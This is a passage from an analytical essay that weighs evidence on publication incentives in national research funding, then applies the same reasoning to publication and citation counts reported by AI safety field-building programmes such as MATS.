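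Suppose a country's authors submit 100 articles a year and the journal accepts seven. If submissions rise by 46% and acceptances stay the same, the acceptance rate falls from 7% to 4.8%. The 46 extra rejections take up editors' and perhaps reviewers' time. The Scholarly Kitchen pointed out that authors then send a rejected article to one lower-ranked journal after another, which repeats the work each time.

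This would be dilution, because the country still produces seven articles good enough for *Science*. Under diversion, it would produce fewer than seven.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it first appears. The Scholarly Kitchen reported that bonuses had no effect on publication success, but the range for articles published is wide enough to include a 46% rise, which would match the rise in submissions. The fall in the acceptance rate is better evidence, but it was no longer statistically significant once Franzoni and colleagues adjusted for international collaboration and the nationality of the journal's editors.

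Their measure of acceptance can also show a fall where none occurred, because they added one to each country's number of published articles to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. A country that submits 40 articles and publishes none has a measured rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If it submits 58 the next year and again publishes none, its measured rate drops to 1.7%. This fall of almost a third is about the size of the estimated effect of cash bonuses.

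*Science* also published about 800 articles a year throughout the decade, however many submissions it received. A country could publish more there only if others published less. Germany and Spain may therefore have gained a larger share of those articles without any increase in the world's best research.

### Three countries with doubtful dates

The result for cash bonuses depends on only three countries. Franzoni and colleagues date China's bonuses to 2001 and have data for only one earlier year, so in effect they compare China in 2000 with China over the following nine years, when its research was expanding very quickly. But Nanjing University had been paying bonuses since about 1990. The study also dates Turkey's bonuses to 2008, although Turkey had paid authors since 1993. Some of the measured change may therefore be ordinary growth in countries where authors were already receiving bonuses.

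The estimates also depend on how the model adjusts for that growth. When Franzoni and colleagues controlled for research spending, collaboration and the editors' nationality, bonuses were associated with 42% more submissions. When they replaced research spending with a country's total scientific output, the estimate fell to 28%, and the estimate for career rewards fell from 10% to almost zero. The lower estimates could be too low, because incentives may also raise total output, and adjusting for it would then remove part of their effect.

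Franzoni and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for causality. They also had no data on individuals, so they could not tell whether the same people submitted more often or more people began to submit. The first would suggest that authors were trying repeatedly for a bonus, while the second might mean that a country's research community was growing.

### Funding formulas in 31 countries

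Checchi and colleagues studied performance-based funding of universities, using papers from the whole Scopus database. They found that the number of papers rose by 19% when a country introduced such a system, and that this gain then shrank by about 1.2 percentage points a year. At that rate the gain would take about 16 years to disappear, although they describe it as fading after a few years. They could observe only the systems of Finland and the United Kingdom for that long.

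The 19% estimate assumes that output would otherwise have grown at a steady rate. But Scopus was adding journals throughout the period, and there is no reason to think it did so evenly. When Checchi and colleagues allowed the worldwide change in output to vary from year to year, the estimated gain fell to about 14% and was no longer statistically significant, with a 95% range from a fall of 6% to a rise of 40%. The evidence for even a temporary increase in volume is fairly weak.

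Neither of the two measures of impact showed a fall in the average. The share of a country's papers in the most-cited tenth of journals did not change noticeably. Citations per paper, adjusted for field and year, rose by about five points, for example from 10% above the world average to 15% above it. This rise was only weakly significant, and scientists' tendency to cite their own country's work could explain part of it.

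Checchi and colleagues found that after about six years, output was 17% higher under systems based on peer review and 8% higher under those based on publication and citation data. They had expected the data-based systems to raise volume more, because papers are easy to count. Neither figure is reliable, since both lose statistical significance when the model allows the worldwide change to vary by year. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that formulas based on counts have an especially large effect on volume.

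Volume grew most in the social sciences and humanities. Under peer review, it was 38% higher in the social sciences and 35% higher in the humanities after about six years, while medicine showed no clear change. Some of this growth may come from researchers moving work from local journals to indexed ones.

The study is a poor test of paying by the paper because of how it classifies countries. It treats Australia as a peer-review system from 2002, so the estimates exclude the introduction of Australia's publication count. It places Spain and Romania in the comparison group, as countries with no system, because their payments went to individuals. China, South Africa and Turkey are not in the sample. The closest cases in the sample are the weighted publication counts of Norway and Denmark.

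Countries that adopted a system early are also part of the comparison group for those that adopted one later. If Finland's output jumped after its reform and then slowed as the effect wore off, a country that introduced a system during the slowdown would look better by comparison, even if its own reform had no effect. The model allows the effect to fade, but only at the same rate within each group of countries.

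Checchi and colleagues' estimates are too uncertain to support their conclusion that performance-based funding is very useful for raising a country's impact permanently. They could not separate the effect of being assessed from the effect of the money, because too few countries had assessment without funding. They also could not check for plagiarism and fraud, which they mention as possible side effects. Fabricated papers add to a country's output, and other researchers may cite them for years before anyone exposes them.

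### Spending, competition and highly cited papers

National spending figures are hard to compare, partly because some countries treat doctoral candidates as employees and others treat them as students. Sandström and Van den Besselaar (2018), in *Funding, evaluation, and the performance of national research systems*, tried to avoid this problem by looking at changes instead of levels. They defined a country's efficiency as the percentage increase in its highly cited papers divided by the percentage increase in its research funding. If a country's funding rose by 20% and its number of highly cited papers by 30%, its efficiency would be 1.5.

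Sandström and Van den Besselaar found that changes in funding explained most of the variation among the 17 countries they studied. They then asked what might explain the rest. Countries that awarded more of their money through competition for project grants, such as the United Kingdom and Finland, tended to be less efficient than those with more secure institutional funding, such as the Netherlands and Spain. Countries where expert committees regularly evaluated past research were considerably more efficient. Countries that gave university managers more freedom tended to be less efficient, and the researchers suggest this may be because managers gain power at the expense of researchers.

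These results are not evidence for or against paying for papers. The measure of success was highly cited papers, and some of the evaluation systems had no link to funding. The data did not support performance-related funding as an explanation for the differences between countries.

With only 17 countries and several competing explanations, one or two unusual cases could change the results. A country that starts with few highly cited papers can also double their number more easily than one that starts with many. And governments may introduce more competition because they are already worried about their country's research, in which case poor performance would have caused the policy.

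An older comparison by Auranen and Nieminen (2010) looked at university funding in eight countries and found no straightforward connection between financial incentives and efficiency, according to *The dangers of performance-based research funding in non-competitive higher education systems* (2018). That article, which is about Italy, argues that national incentives can work as intended only if universities distribute the money internally by the same standard. If so, two countries with identical formulas could get different results, and comparing the formulas alone would not explain why.

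### Britain: paying for quality

Britain's Research Excellence Framework rewards the quality of research rather than the number of papers. Expert panels grade research from one star to four, and in the 2014 assessment only the top two grades earned funding. Universities usually submitted no more than four works per researcher, so a fifth paper brought in no more money unless it was better than one of the other four.

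Banal-Estañol, Jofre-Bonet and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-based research funding*, studied how such funding affected economics and business at 81 British universities, using American universities for comparison. Their method, synthetic control, matches each British university with a weighted average of American universities that had a very similar record before the policy began. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between the two afterwards.

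The study matched the universities on data from 2001 to 2008 and measured the gap from 2009 to 2014. Britain already had a milder assessment in the earlier period, so the study estimates the effect of strengthening the incentives, not of introducing them.

| Estimated effect per British university | 2009–2011 | 2012–2014 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | +6 | +35 | +41 |
| Publications in top journals | −7 | +16 | +11 (not significant) |

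The figures for the two halves are sums of yearly estimates. The 41 additional publications come to about seven a year, or a tenth of the average output of universities in the sample. The increase in top-journal articles was statistically significant only in 2013 and 2014. Banal-Estañol and colleagues think this may be because such journals take a long time to publish an article. The increase was concentrated in the Russell Group of research-intensive universities, which published about 39 more articles each in top journals over the six years. Other universities had no significant increase.

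The number of publications per author did not change. Banal-Estañol and colleagues conclude that universities responded by hiring more academics rather than helping existing staff publish more. If so, part of the gain may have been matched by losses at the institutions those academics left. But the study counts only people who publish, so an existing lecturer who first published in 2012 would appear as a new author. The result could also mean that the incentives led staff who had not been publishing to start, as Norwegian managers said their indicator had done in some departments.

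The estimates for quality are hard to reconcile. Only about a quarter of the additional publications were in top journals, compared with just over half of all publications in the sample. That should have lowered the share of British work in top journals, yet the study reports that the share rose in both economics and business. This is probably because the researchers built a different synthetic university for each measure, so the estimates need not be consistent with each other.

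The estimated effect also depends on the method. A simple difference-in-differences comparison gave about 21 additional publications per university each year, three times the synthetic control estimate. Banal-Estañol and colleagues trust synthetic control more because British and American trends already differed before 2009. Neither method can remove the effects of other British changes in the same years. From 2012, for example, English universities could charge students up to £9,000 a year, nearly three times the previous limit, which may have given popular subjects such as business more money for staff.

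If the estimate is roughly right, the number of papers can rise under a system that doesn't pay for volume. Growth in papers after a funding reform is therefore not enough to show that universities were responding to a payment per paper, since competition for staff and prestige could have a similar effect. National assessments also don't always visibly change a country's output. Wang and Hicks (2013), whose work Banal-Estañol and colleagues review, found three turning points in British publication data between 1981 and 2011, but could link only one of them to any of the six national assessments in that period.

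### How little of the evidence is causal

Reviewers are generally pessimistic about this research. *From Effects of Governance to Causes of Epistemic Change* (2024), an article in the journal *Minerva*, argues that attempts to identify the effects of science policies on research have largely failed. It cites a review by Thomas and colleagues (2020), who found that studies of performance-based evaluation were often merely descriptive, rarely used a framework that would allow comparison, and could not establish effects on particular kinds of research.

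To show that a policy caused a change, researchers have to establish that the policy came first, that the two are correlated, and that nothing else explains the correlation. Even the first is difficult here, since the three international studies give different starting dates for the same countries, partly because they are based on different reforms.

| Country | Franzoni and colleagues | Checchi and colleagues | Banal-Estañol and colleagues |
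|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2006 | 2002 | 1995 |
| Belgium | 2006 | 2003 | 2003 |
| Italy | 2009 | 2011 | 2001 |
| Norway | 2006 | 2003 | 2005 |

The results of the other two studies depend on these dates, while Banal-Estañol and colleagues list them only as background. If Australian universities began to respond in 1993, as Butler believed, a model that dates the reform to 2002 or 2006 counts years when universities were already responding as years before the policy.

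The *Minerva* article is also sceptical of getting around the problem by asking researchers directly. Many interviewers ask how a policy has affected someone's work, which assumes that it has. In one study, five historians said an evaluation system had changed the way they published, but their publication lists showed no such change. Researchers in Denmark commented almost entirely on the harm done by the national indicator, but the same study found no major changes overall. These cases are a reason for caution about the Spanish interviews, in which researchers described what sounded like diversion.

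Evidence is more persuasive when a specific rule is followed by an odd change that is hard to explain otherwise. After Czech evaluators began to reward books that met certain minimum criteria, the number of such books rose sharply, and universities and departments often published their own academics' work. Yuret's finding that Turkish researchers kept the number of authors per paper just low enough to qualify for payment is convincing for the same reason. But this kind of evidence mostly concerns how researchers package and label their work. Equally clear signs of a change in the quality of the research are much harder to find.

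Traag says a convincing study must trace a policy's effects from national rules to individual researchers and back up to national figures. According to the *Minerva* article, it is also doubtful that anyone can do this, because too many other influences, such as grant agencies and each discipline's standards, affect the same decisions as the policy. The article therefore recommends starting with an observed change in research and working backwards to its causes, which might include a funding rule.

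Starting with a visible change in research and looking for its cause could help to explain a surge in weak papers, but it is less useful to a government deciding whether to introduce a payment. This approach would miss payments that changed nothing. Governments could make a payment's effects easier to measure by introducing it at some universities a few years before others, ideally choosing the first group by lottery.

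## Publication counts in AI safety field-building reports

AI safety field-building brings people into research on the risks of advanced AI and supports their work through fellowships, courses, events and shared computing. Philanthropic funders, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), pay for much of it. Unlike the national schemes, field-building has no set payment per paper, but programmes still publicise how many papers their participants have written, and that number can influence what the programmes do.

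### What the programmes report

The most detailed figures come from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with about 100 mentors. Fellows in summer 2027 will receive a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing and free housing. MATS reports more than 215 publications in four years, with more than 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59 (59 of the publications have at least 59 citations each).

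Its calls for applications include earlier versions of these totals. The ratios in the last two columns are approximate because they use the rounded totals.

| MATS document | People | Papers | Citations | Papers per person | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for the ninth cohort | 450+ | 115+ | 5,200+ | 0.26 | 45 |
| Call for summer 2026 | 446 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 0.34 | 49 |
| Guide for applicants | 500+ | 160+ | 7,800+ | 0.32 | 49 |
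| Call for autumn 2026 | 527 | 200+ | 12,300+ | 0.38 | 62 |
| Residency call, August 2026 | 630+ | 215+ | 17,000+ | 0.34 | 79 |

The number of papers grew by 87% between the first and last rows, while citations more than tripled. Average impact therefore rose with volume, the opposite of what critics of paper counts would expect.

However, we can learn little about the newer papers from this, because each row covers everything since the programme began and older papers keep collecting citations. Even if none of the 65 papers added after the summer 2026 call had been cited by August, the other 150 would have all 17,000 citations and the average across 215 papers would still be 79. The total and the h-index can't fall as a programme adds papers, so they wouldn't reveal a decline either. The definitions may also have changed, since the earliest call counts papers on the preprint server arXiv,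 while the current website counts "research publications".

Sorting the fellows by cohort gives the opposite impression. *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS data that is not on the fellowship's website, lists fellows by the last cohort they attended. Cohort numbers ending in .1 appear to mark fellows who stayed for an extension.

| Last cohort | Fellows | Published at least once | Mean citations |
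|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 26 | 54% | 41.7 |
| 5.1 | 25 | 76% | 45.9 |
| 6.0 | 42 | 62% | 33.0 |
| 6.1 | 33 | 94% | 37.8 |
| 7.0 | 27 | 70% | 10.3 |
| 7.1 | 46 | 80% | 18.9 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 48% | 0.9 |
| 8.1 | 75 | 63% | 8.3 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 14% | 2.2 |

Mean citations fall from more than 40 to about 2 as the programme grows. A decline is almost inevitable, as with Pillay's figures for South African medicine, because the ninth cohort had had about six months to publish, compared with about two years for the sixth. A fair comparison would count each cohort's papers and citations at the same point, such as two years after that cohort finished.

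In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 68% of respondents said they had published alignment research, but the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. Only 72 people responded, or 46% of those eligible. The share among all eligible alumni could be anywhere from about 31%, if none of the other 85 or so had published, to about 85%, if all of them had.

In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, about 64% of the 106 respondents whose cohort is known had published something, and 33% had a paper at a leading conference (calculated from the cohort figures). MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. For the sixth and seventh cohorts, though, the publication rates are within 11 percentage points of those in the table above. The groups are small and the table's data are more recent, so some bias may remain.

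The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, lends researchers time on its computing cluster. In *AISN #45*, its newsletter reviewing 2024, the center reported that the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers with more than 4,000 citations, or about 37 per paper. It also reported supporting 77 papers in 2024 alone, so most of the total was recent.

It is unclear how much credit for a paper should go to a compute cluster. Some teams could not have run their experiments without it, while others would have rented computers elsewhere. More than one programme can also count the same paper. If a MATS fellow uses the cluster and has a grant from a third organisation, all three can report the fellow's paper, and a funder who adds their totals will count it three times.

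### One paper, three counts

Suppose three fellows from the same programme write a paper with three other people. Adding up the fellows' publication lists gives three papers, and counting distinct titles gives one. Fractional counting gives half a paper, because the fellows are three of the six authors. All three numbers are correct, but readers can't compare a report's count with others unless the report states its method.

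The choice of counting method also affects measured growth over time. For example, three fellows in one cohort might each write a paper with a single mentor, while three fellows in the next cohort might all work on the same three papers, each with six authors.

| | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on the fellows' lists | 3 | 9 |
| Titles | 3 | 3 |
| Fractional count | 1.5 | 1.5 |

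Fellows in the second cohort have publication lists three times as long as those in the first, but the programme has produced the same number of papers and its share of the authorship is unchanged.

Something similar has happened across much of science. In *More Papers, Not More Output*, Leibel (2026) studied the first ten years of researchers' publishing careers at institutions in North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. The main analysis covers about 91,000 people who first published between 1996 and 2015. The table compares those who started in 1996–99 with those who started in 2011–14.

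| Field | Papers per person | Authors per paper | Output adjusted for co-authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Earth and environment | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

Early-career researchers now have much longer publication lists, but their output has hardly changed when credit for each paper is divided among its authors. Leibel repeated the analysis with 16 combinations of data and methods in each field. No field showed a robust increase in adjusted output, and the life sciences showed a robust decline.

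Leibel did not divide papers equally. The method assumes that authors' names appear roughly in order of contribution and averages over all the ways of dividing the credit that fit this order. In the basic version, the author in position *i* of *n* receives

(1/*n*)(1/*i* + 1/(*i* + 1) + … + 1/*n*).

With six authors, the shares from largest to smallest are about 0.41, 0.24, 0.16, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.03. Leibel gives the second-largest share to the last author because studies find that last authors usually contribute more than those in the middle. The three fellows together receive about 0.67 of the credit for the six-author paper if they are its first three authors, but only about 0.19 if they are third, fourth and fifth. Equal division would give them 0.5 in either case.

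These results apply to AI safety only by analogy. The five fields do not include computer science, and the main analysis covers only people who published for at least ten years, whereas most MATS alumni left the programme much more recently. Effort may have risen even though adjusted output stayed constant, since a typical paper may now require more work. Researchers may also be dividing their results into smaller papers, although the constant adjusted output removes one of the main reasons for thinking so.

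Italy and Spain, which both have national evaluations, were exceptions to the general pattern. Leibel suggests that their adjusted output may appear to have grown because researchers there switched to publishing in the international journals that the databases cover.

MATS appears to count each paper once in its headline figure, even if three fellows worked on it. But a fellow who makes small contributions to four papers from other groups still adds four times as much to the figure as one who spends the same months leading a single project.

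### Other causes of a rising count

A programme can report more papers simply because it has trained more people. Between MATS's call for its ninth cohort and its August 2026 figures, the number of papers rose by 87%. The number of people trained rose by 40% and papers per person by 34%, so having more people accounts for slightly over half of the growth. Papers per person would have risen anyway as alumni had more time to publish, so the rest of the growth does not show that later fellows were more productive.

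A programme can also choose people who would have published without it. The unsigned analysis used application data to predict which fellows would publish. Given one fellow who published and one who did not, the model would rate the first as more likely to publish about 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because the analysis tested the model on the same small groups of fellows used to build it. In the eighth and ninth cohorts, the best single predictor was the score reviewers gave an applicant's earlier publication record.

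Even if a programme has no effect on anyone's research, its publication rate will rise by 20 percentage points if it admits applicants with a 70% chance of publishing instead of applicants with a 50% chance. MATS now accepts only about 4% to 7% of applicants, so it could select heavily for people who are already likely to publish.

In the 2024 alumni survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that their paper depended on MATS could honestly answer "possibly". Some alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. Earlier publication raises the count in this year's report but not the eventual number of papers. Only 8% said the quality of their publication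 was much higher because of the programme.

New funding can raise the number of AI safety papers partly by leading researchers to relabel work they were already doing. For example, the first area listed in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research is adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail. Researchers worked on this long before many of them described it as AI safety.

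Relabelling matters less for a programme that counts everything its participants write. But if the programme broadens its scope, it can count a wider range of papers without changing its definition of a paper. MATS, for example, once stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. It has added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations.

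AI writing tools can raise publication counts by reducing the time each paper takes, and they save proportionally more time on papers with little research behind them. Suppose a careful paper takes 300 hours of research and 100 hours of writing, while a slight one takes 60 hours of each. If a tool halves the writing time, the careful paper takes 350 hours instead of 400, so a researcher can produce 14% more of them in the same time. The slight paper takes 90 hours instead of 120, which allows 33% more. Faster writing would then encourage dilution even if the reward per paper stayed the same.

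The effect could be more favourable if the tools also speed up the research. Many AI safety experiments consist of running code on language models, and an assistant that writes the code could let a fellow test more ideas or check results more thoroughly. Leibel used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to edit the language of the study and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to help write the code, so the tools can help with both the writing and the research in one paper.

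Leibel's results provide almost no evidence about how large these effects are. The publication data end in 2024, and even the most recent group in the main analysis began publishing in 2015, so most of their papers predate today's tools. The effect on a fellowship will be hard to measure from its own publication totals, because fellows and other researchers gained access to the tools at about the same time. If each cohort publishes more than the last, the tools rather than the training may have caused some of the increase.

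### How a count could become an incentive

A funder can create a price per paper without announcing one. Suppose two programmes have each spent $3 million and are asking for $3 million more, and one has produced 30 papers while the other has produced 15. A funder who compares them will see costs of $100,000 and $200,000 per paper. The programme with 15 papers then has a reason to admit people who already publish, steer fellows towards short projects, and encourage them to join other groups' papers. It could do all this without anyone intending to lower the quality of the research.

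Funders' published criteria give little sign of such a comparison. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* aims to help new people enter the field, support those already in it and contribute to public discussion. It names MATS as an example of a programme Coefficient Giving has funded. Its general goal is "increasing the number of careers devoted to these problems", and it does not mention a target for papers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* include how important the results would be, whether the team can deliver them, and whether someone else would soon do similar work anyway, none of which can be measured by counting papers.

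Published criteria may not capture everything that persuades a grantmaker. *What's wrong with grantmaking* points out that grantmakers have to judge the applicant's view of the field, the project and the applicant at once. It also expected a surge of donations when Anthropic and OpenAI went public. If money grows faster than the number of people able to judge proposals, simple figures such as paper counts may become more attractive. Funders can also make large grants on other kinds of limited evidence. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, the organisation Kairos raised $50 million after what it described as a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

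There is better evidence that publications influence selection. MATS (2026), a summary of the same unsigned analysis, recommends that reviewers keep scoring applicants' publication records because these records were the most consistent signal across cohorts. It also recommends giving less weight to a coding test that predicted admission but not mentors' later ratings.

The case for scoring applicants' publication records is less clear if the scores are judged by how well they predict mentors' ratings. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found no feature that strongly predicted those ratings in all three cohorts studied, although reviewers had scored publication records in only two of them. There is more direct evidence that earlier publications predict later ones. A programme that relies on this evidence will tend to admit people who publish, whether or not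 they would learn or contribute most.

MATS also tells applicants that publications, blog posts and software projects can all help to demonstrate research ability, and suggests publishing posts to build a track record. Coefficient Giving staff also supervise fellows through MATS, and their MATS page, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, lists co-authorship of relevant papers as one example of a suitable background, alongside education and work experience.

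Fellows have their own reasons to publish. An earlier MATS retrospective found that more than 60% of fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle to their career at the end of the programme. In the economic model, *α* for these fellows includes a better chance of a job or grant, so it would be above zero even if MATS never reported publication counts.

Other MATS decisions suggest that the programme is not trying to maximise papers. For an extension in spring 2024, MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied, based on their mentors' endorsements, the quality of their research plans and whether they had obtained outside funding. The extension was partly meant to help fellows publish their findings, but the number of publications they already had was not a criterion.

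The new MATS Residency supports researchers for 6 to 24 months. MATS is looking for questions that take years to produce results, and it tells applicants that they do not need an extensive publication record and that their best work may be confidential or unpublished. A programme trying to produce as many papers as possible would have little reason to offer a residency on these terms.

The evidence supports only some steps in the process. Programmes report papers, and at least one, MATS, considers earlier publications when choosing participants. There is no evidence that a funder renewed a grant because of the count or that a programme changed its selection to raise it. MATS might well consider publications without pressure from funders, since past publications are a reasonable sign that someone can finish a research project. Dated records of grant decisions and selection rules would help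 show whether funders influenced selection.

### The case for volume and new entrants

A young field may need more researchers before it can produce much excellent research. On this view, a modest first paper is useful mainly because its author has learned to choose a question, run experiments and explain the results. Even an uncited paper may help its author get a job in which they do better work. The number of people who complete a first project would then be a sensible measure of training.

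This argument also makes diversion less of a concern, because new entrants have no earlier AI safety research to neglect. An additional weak paper from one of them is more likely to be dilution, as it probably was at Norway's less research-intensive institutions. But new entrants do give up something. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey said the programme had slightly affected their relationship with their doctoral supervisor, because they had left for a while to do unrelated work. Another thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their job.

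Mentors' time may be a larger loss. Neel Nanda, who runs a research team at Google DeepMind, reported in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* that he had mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 MATS papers in three years. Those papers make up between about a seventh and a quarter of the programme's output, depending on which of its published totals is used. If experienced researchers spend time on weak papers instead of important work of their own, research effort is diverted even though the fellows had none to divert.

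Raising the number of papers per mentor could also make the training worse. In the 2024 survey, 72% of alumni said mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value. Mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. A programme that gave each mentor more fellows could therefore produce more papers while teaching each fellow less.

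If the goal is to bring people into the field, the defence of volume is a better argument for reporting people's careers than for reporting their publications. Publication counts omit a fellow who joins a government institute and writes confidential evaluations, but they include someone who publishes one paper and returns to an unrelated job.

### Citations within a small field

Citations are hard to interpret in a small field that is growing quickly, though they look like a natural correction for a publication count that ignores quality. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers and each new paper cites ten of them. If 500 new papers appear in a year, the older ones receive an average of five citations each. If 1,000 appear, they receive ten. The average citation count doubles because more people are writing, although the older papers are no better than before. Traag described the same effect for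 countries whose scientists prefer to cite one another.

Members of one programme may also cite each other because they share mentors and offices, but this cannot explain most of MATS's 17,000 citations. Even if each of its 215 papers cited ten others from the programme, that would account for only 2,150 citations, or about 13%. The rest could still come mainly from elsewhere in the AI safety community, so the total alone does not show how widely researchers outside that community use the work.

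An average of 79 citations per paper also has no obvious standard of comparison. Machine-learning papers can collect citations quickly, and a few very successful ones could account for much of the total. Comparing each paper with others from the same year and subject would help, as would reporting the median and the number of highly cited papers. But the subject is hard to define. A safety paper with a small audience may look weak when compared with all machine-learning papers, and the result of comparing it only with other safety papers will depend on which ones the evaluator includes.

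A more basic problem is that AI safety research is supposed to reduce risk, which publication and citation counts don't measure. Aksnes and colleagues found no evidence that citations reflect soundness or value to society, the qualities that matter most in safety research. A safety method may attract citations because developers find it useful for making models more capable, while an evaluation that persuades a company to delay a dangerous model may never appear in a journal.

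### Other measures

MATS already collects several other kinds of information about its fellows.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Working in AI alignment, transparency or security | 75% of alumni from before 2026 | Some would have entered the field anyway |
| Founding an organisation | About 10% of alumni | Does not show what the organisation achieved |
| Paper at a leading conference | 33% of 106 survey respondents | Leaves out confidential and policy work |
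| Mentors' ratings | Averages of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 in four cohorts | Mentors judge fellows they helped to choose and train |
| Scores for research plans | Almost no relationship with later publications | Scoring rules changed between cohorts |

The mentors' ratings are some evidence against a fall in quality, since they stayed almost level from the sixth cohort to the ninth while the programme grew. But mentors may rate fellows against others they have supervised, and then the average would stay level even if the whole group improved or declined. The ratings for different qualities were also closely correlated. Mentors seem to have formed one overall impression of each fellow, so the separate scores for research skill and knowledge of AI safety add little information.

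The research plans were meant to be another measure of quality. In MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the plans' scores barely correlated with whether fellows in three cohorts later published (0.08, −0.03 and 0.04). The scores' correlation with mentors' ratings fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Reviewers may have scored inconsistently, or planning how to reduce AI risk may take different qualities from publishing. If the scores do measure something important, a programme that chose people by their expected publications would miss it.

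Reporting both the number of titles and the fractional count would make publication figures easier to interpret and take little extra work. A programme could also report how many papers had a fellow as first author and separate conference papers from blog posts. Experts could read a random sample from each cohort without knowing which programme or year the papers came from. This would take more work than counting, but it would be feasible for a programme with about 200 papers. Random sampling would also prevent the programme from presenting only its best papers.

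None of these measures shows what would have happened without the programme. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* examined 17 programmes, the oldest of which, AI Safety Camp, began in 2018. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Those that discussed what would have happened without the programme relied on participants' own estimates. The same source acknowledges that most of these programmes are small and short, with little time or training for evaluation.

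MATS is better placed than most to make this comparison. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort and about 600 reached the final stage. It made about 120 offers and waitlisted another 63 people. After two years, researchers could compare the careers, fractional paper counts and most important work of the people just above and just below the cut-off. Both groups would have access to the same AI writing tools and face the same job market. A lottery for the last few places would be better still, because mentors presumably had good reasons for ranking some applicants higher.

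One cohort would probably be too small to distinguish a substantial effect from no effect. If 60% of the 120 people with offers published within two years, compared with 45% of the 63 on the waiting list, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 30. MATS would need to combine several cohorts to detect a substantial effect, and even more to detect a change in the small number of papers that matter most.
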